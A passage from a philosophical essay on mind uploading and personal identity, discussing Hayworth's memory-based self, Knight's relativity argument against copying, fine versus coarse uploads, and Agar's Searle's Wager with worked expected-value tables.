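Hayworth also argues for identifying a person with the information in their brain by distinguishing the "POVself", which is what someone is experiencing at a given moment, from the "MEMself", which is their whole store of memories, skills and habits. Two people who stand in turn in the same corner of a room have almost the same POVself, so it contains very little of what makes each of them unique. A person can also lose much of the MEMself without noticing. Brain damage destroyed Clive Wearing's memories of past events and his ability to form new ones. He kept writing in his notebook that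 he had just become conscious for the first time, but he seemed entirely normal while playing the piano. Hayworth concludes that people mistakenly look for themselves in the POVself instead of the MEMself, which an upload would inherit.

These cases show that the feeling of being the same person is an unreliable guide, but they don't establish that the store of memories is the person. Hayworth admits that science provides only facts, and that people have to decide for themselves what to regard as their true self. Someone who cares about the survival of their living brain is therefore not making the scientific mistake that his title suggests.

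Hayworth also imagines making a perfect copy of a man called John. Beforehand, John agrees that it doesn't matter which of the two men a researcher later pricks with a pin. After the copying, the man who will be pricked is afraid and the other is relieved. Hayworth calls this illogical, because the differences between them are trivial. But when the pin goes in, only the man who was afraid will remember this conversation from his side of the room. His special concern for his own future is reasonable on a psychological view, although a follower of Parfit would say he should care almost as much about the other man, who shares nearly all his memories.

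### Knight's argument against copying

Anyone who thinks a person survives in a copy has to explain what happens when there are two. Knight (2025), in *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*, argues that there is no satisfactory explanation. His argument concerns three assumptions:

- **Supervenience:** some physical state is enough by itself to produce a particular person's conscious state.
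- **Identity:** if that physical state develops into another that also produces a conscious state, both conscious states belong to the same person.
- **Copiability:** someone can produce the physical state again elsewhere without preventing other instances of it from developing.

Suppose the state produces Alice with her eyes closed, and someone creates that state in two places too far apart for light to travel between them in the time available. By Supervenience, Alice is in both places. She opens her eyes, and the view is different in each place. Knight asks whether Alice sees neither view, both or just one.

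Alice must see at least one copy's view, because each copy would have seen its own view if it had been the only one, and the distant copy cannot affect it. She can't see both views, because what each copy experiences depends only on its own surroundings. But nothing could determine that she sees just one. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which copy came first, so the order couldn't determine which copy is Alice, and no signal could stop the other copy from being Alice. Knight gives a similar argument for copies made one after another, in which what Alice experiences now would have to depend on whether someone copies her later.

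Knight concludes that either nobody can copy conscious states or people have no lasting identity. Either way, he says, no scientist could upload *him*. He prefers to hold that people do have a lasting identity, partly because a scientist has no reason to trust an experiment unless she expects to be the same person when it ends. He expects critics to cite Parfit's divided-brain case, and replies that such cases already assume someone can duplicate a mind.

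The three assumptions do conflict. Relativity adds little, as Knight partly concedes, because two computers in neighbouring rooms raise the same problem. The conflict comes from treating Alice as one person who must have one future. Parfit would say that Alice has two successors, each of whom sees one view and remembers closing her eyes, so nobody has to see both views at once. This reply rejects Identity in Knight's sense, but it isn't circular, because Knight also assumes Copiability to derive his contradiction, and a critic may describe what would happen if it were true.

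Giving up Identity would also harm science less than he suggests. Scientists need reliable memories and records, but one scientist can finish an experiment that another began. A biological theorist can instead escape the contradiction by denying that a brain's state determines whose experience it produces. Similarly, the state of Chalmers's twin does not make the twin Chalmers. Knight would answer that on this view an upload still isn't the original person. His argument therefore shows that strict identity is incompatible with copying, but it gives no reason to think that an upload would be unconscious. He allows that a computer could be conscious without lasting identity.

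### Two uploads from one scan

DigiDave and Alice's copies are perfect, but the accuracy of a real upload would depend on the choice of model. Suppose technicians destroy Ada's brain while scanning it, and two teams build uploads from the scan. The fine upload represents ion channels and some of the chemistry inside cells. The coarse upload represents only spikes and a single number for the strength of each synapse. Suppose both are conscious.

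They could still differ in memory. The ferret experiments described earlier suggest that some cells store information internally, and the coarse upload has no way to store it. They could also differ in character, because the coarse upload leaves out the slower chemical signals that affect mood, and its makers have to imitate the effects of those signals another way.

The fine upload might be no closer to Ada than the coarse one. A structural scan doesn't reveal every property of a synapse, so a team that models more properties has to guess more of them. If the fine team filled in the unknown properties with typical human values, its upload might have Ada's memories but a different temperament. The coarse team might have adjusted its simpler model until it behaved the way Ada's friends describe her.

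Suppose that the fine upload has 95 per cent of Ada's memories and 70 per cent of her character traits, and the coarse upload has 80 per cent of her memories and 90 per cent of her traits. Let *w* be the weight given to memory, from 0 to 1, with the rest given to character. The closeness of each upload to Ada is then

fine: 0.95*w* + 0.70(1 − *w*),  coarse: 0.80*w* + 0.90(1 − *w*).

The fine upload is closer when *w* is above 4/7 (about 0.57), the coarse one is closer when *w* is below it, and the two are equal at 4/7. The scan does not determine the right weight, so the answer, like the share of conscious models, depends on a measure that someone has to choose.

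On a biological view, neither upload is Ada, whatever the grain of the simulation. On a psychological view, either might have been Ada if it were the only one, but they can't both be Ada, so the view needs a further rule. If the rule is that branching ends a person's existence, Ada died because two teams uploaded her instead of one.

A closest-continuer theory identifies Ada with one of the two uploads, but which one depends on the exact weight given to memory. At a weight of 0.58, Ada is the fine upload, and at 0.56, she is the coarse one. It is hard to believe that so small a difference could determine which machine Ada is alive in. If someone then deleted the upload identified as Ada, the theory might even imply that the other had become her.

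Parfit's view fits this case best because the relation he thinks matters, unlike strict identity, comes in degrees. Each upload can therefore continue Ada to some extent. Before the scan, Ada could reasonably care about both, and care more about whichever kept what she valued most in herself. If she were a historian who prized her memories, she might prefer the fine upload, while her children might recognise her more readily in the coarse one.

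If someone keeps making new uploads from the previous upload, the last copy may also have little in common with the original, even though each copy is close to the one before. If each keeps a random 90 per cent of the previous one's memories, the tenth has about 35 per cent of the original's. Ordinary people also forget most of their childhood, though, and they keep forming new memories that connect one decade with the next.

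Whether a simulated brain is the original person may depend as much on how the model was produced as on which model it is. Suppose surgeons replace Ada's neurons with the coarse team's units over ten years, and her temper changes slightly every month. Chalmers thinks it is reasonable to say that a person can survive even a complete redesign of their mind if it happens one part at a time, with enough psychological continuity at each stage. By that standard, Ada survives as the coarse model. If someone started exactly the same model from a scan, with no intermediate stages, anyone who thinks identity depends on those stages would have less reason to consider it Ada.

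Both uploads could sincerely claim to be Ada, but they would be poor judges of whether they were. Like Wearing at the piano, an upload would notice nothing missing until it searched for a particular memory, and even then it might assume that Ada had forgotten it.

Uploads built only from records would have an even weaker claim to be the original person. Chalmers considers whether a superintelligent AI could reconstruct a dead person from videos, writings, medical data and other people's testimony. Many different models would fit such records, and they could differ on anything the person never told anyone.

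### Agar's wager

In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) argues that philosophers' disagreement about uploading is itself a reason to refuse it. He models his argument on Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible reward is infinite, and calls it Searle's Wager, after the philosopher who denies that computers can think. A person who uploads and destroys their brain gets a longer life and a more powerful mind if Searle is wrong, but dies and is replaced by an unconscious machine if he is right. A person who keeps their brain lives either way. Agar thinks that even someone who is 80 per cent confident that computers can think should refuse to upload.

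Agar's table of outcomes includes an upload that is conscious and the original person, and an upload that isn't conscious. It leaves out a conscious upload that is somebody else. On most views of identity, the original person would die in that case too. Let *p* be the probability that the upload is conscious, and *q* the probability that it is the same person if it is conscious. The chance of surviving is then *pq*. For illustration, let *p* be 80 per cent, as in Agar's example, and *q* 50 per cent. Suppose a long biological life is worth 100, a long life as an upload is worth 150, a few months of illness are worth 1 and death is worth 0.

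| Choice | Conscious and the same person (40%) | Conscious but someone else (40%) | Not conscious (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person keeps their brain | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dying person keeps their brain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either person uploads destructively | 150 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With these numbers, a healthy person should refuse to upload, but doubt about consciousness alone would not justify refusing. If a conscious upload were certain to be the same person, uploading would have an expected value of 0.8 × 150, or 120, and would be the better choice. Agar's 20 per cent doubt justifies refusing by itself only if life as an upload is worth less than 125.

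Agar argues that the extra benefit of uploading is small. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, although the average winnings are the same, because the first million buys most of what they want. He expects that people who can upload will already have treatments that keep them alive and healthy for centuries, so they would have little to gain. He also worries that a vastly more intelligent mind might stop caring about its own children.

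Neil Levy disputes this comparison, according to a post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). A million pounds means little to someone who already has several million, but 150 million might still change their life. Similarly, people who have lived for centuries with enhanced brains might still see uploading as life-changing. Levy thinks Agar judges the benefits from the position of people today and the risks from that of people in the future.

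In *Searle's Wager*, Levy also objects to Agar's claim that any chance of death above zero makes uploading irrational, since by that rule crossing a road would be irrational too. According to the blog post *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar later accepted that the size of the risk matters, but he thinks the risk is large because thoughtful people who know all the arguments still disagree. He imagines an all-knowing being who offers to pay someone a small sum if their philosophical views are true and kill them if they are false. Agar is fairly sure of his own views but wouldn't take the bet. The post objects that this example only restates the wager. The example also pairs death with a trivial prize, so little follows from it about a bet with a large one.

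Philosophers' opinions give some idea of how uncertain *q* is. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that people would survive teletransportation, which destroys a body and builds a duplicate from new matter, and 31 per cent thought they would die. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports the views of 1,785 philosophers. On its question about uploading, about 27 per cent chose survival. That figure is closer to an estimate of *pq* than of *q*, since some respondents may have doubted that an upload would be conscious.

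A commenter in a LessWrong discussion with the same title as Agar's paper, *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, thinks it is confused to ask how likely you are to "really go on". If Parfit is right, *q* may not be the probability of any hidden fact. But a person still has to decide how much the upload's future matters to them. If it matters half as much as their own, the expected value is still 0.8 × 0.5 × 150, or 60. If it matters just as much, the value is 120 and even a healthy person should upload.

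Non-destructive uploading avoids the risk of death, but on a biological view it doesn't extend the original person's life. Agar objects to it because he doubts that ordinary humans could live safely beside uploads whose power kept growing. His wager also applies to gradual uploading, at the point where electronics take over from neurons as the main basis of a person's mind. Gradual uploading still looks safer to anyone convinced by Chalmers's optimistic argument, because that argument raises *q*.

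### Someone who is dying anyway

Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for someone with terminal cancer, who has little or nothing to lose. In the table, uploading is worth 60 to such a person and refusing is worth 1. Uploading remains the better choice if the chance of survival is above 1 in 150. Agar considers this an exception because he expects life-extending treatments to arrive before uploading. But as *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* points out, that forecast doesn't help a patient for whom uploading is available and a cure is not.

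The choice is closer if the patient has another treatment. *From Carbon to Silicon*, a student thesis, describes someone with hours to live who can choose between an upload and a dangerous transplant of their brain into a new body. It recommends the upload, arguing that functional and psychological continuity make someone the same person. But a successful transplant also preserves that continuity, and it keeps the brain. If life after a transplant is worth 100, the transplant is better when its chance of success is above 60 per cent.

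Uploading could also leave a dying person worse off than death would. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter mentions a warning by the writer Gwern that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies. If a dying person saw a 1 per cent chance of becoming such a copy, and valued that outcome at −10,000, the expected value of uploading would drop from 60 to about −40. A badly chosen model could also leave an upload in constant distress that it never showed.

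Preserving the brain without running a model yet would postpone most of these risks. Chalmers notes that people can already pay for low-temperature storage after death, although nobody knows whether it keeps enough information. If it does, doctors might later upload the brain or revive it, and reviving it would satisfy a biological theorist. Hayworth's proposed plastic resin might preserve the wiring better, but it kills the tissue, so uploading would be the only option. With either method, the patient would have to trust strangers to choose the model.
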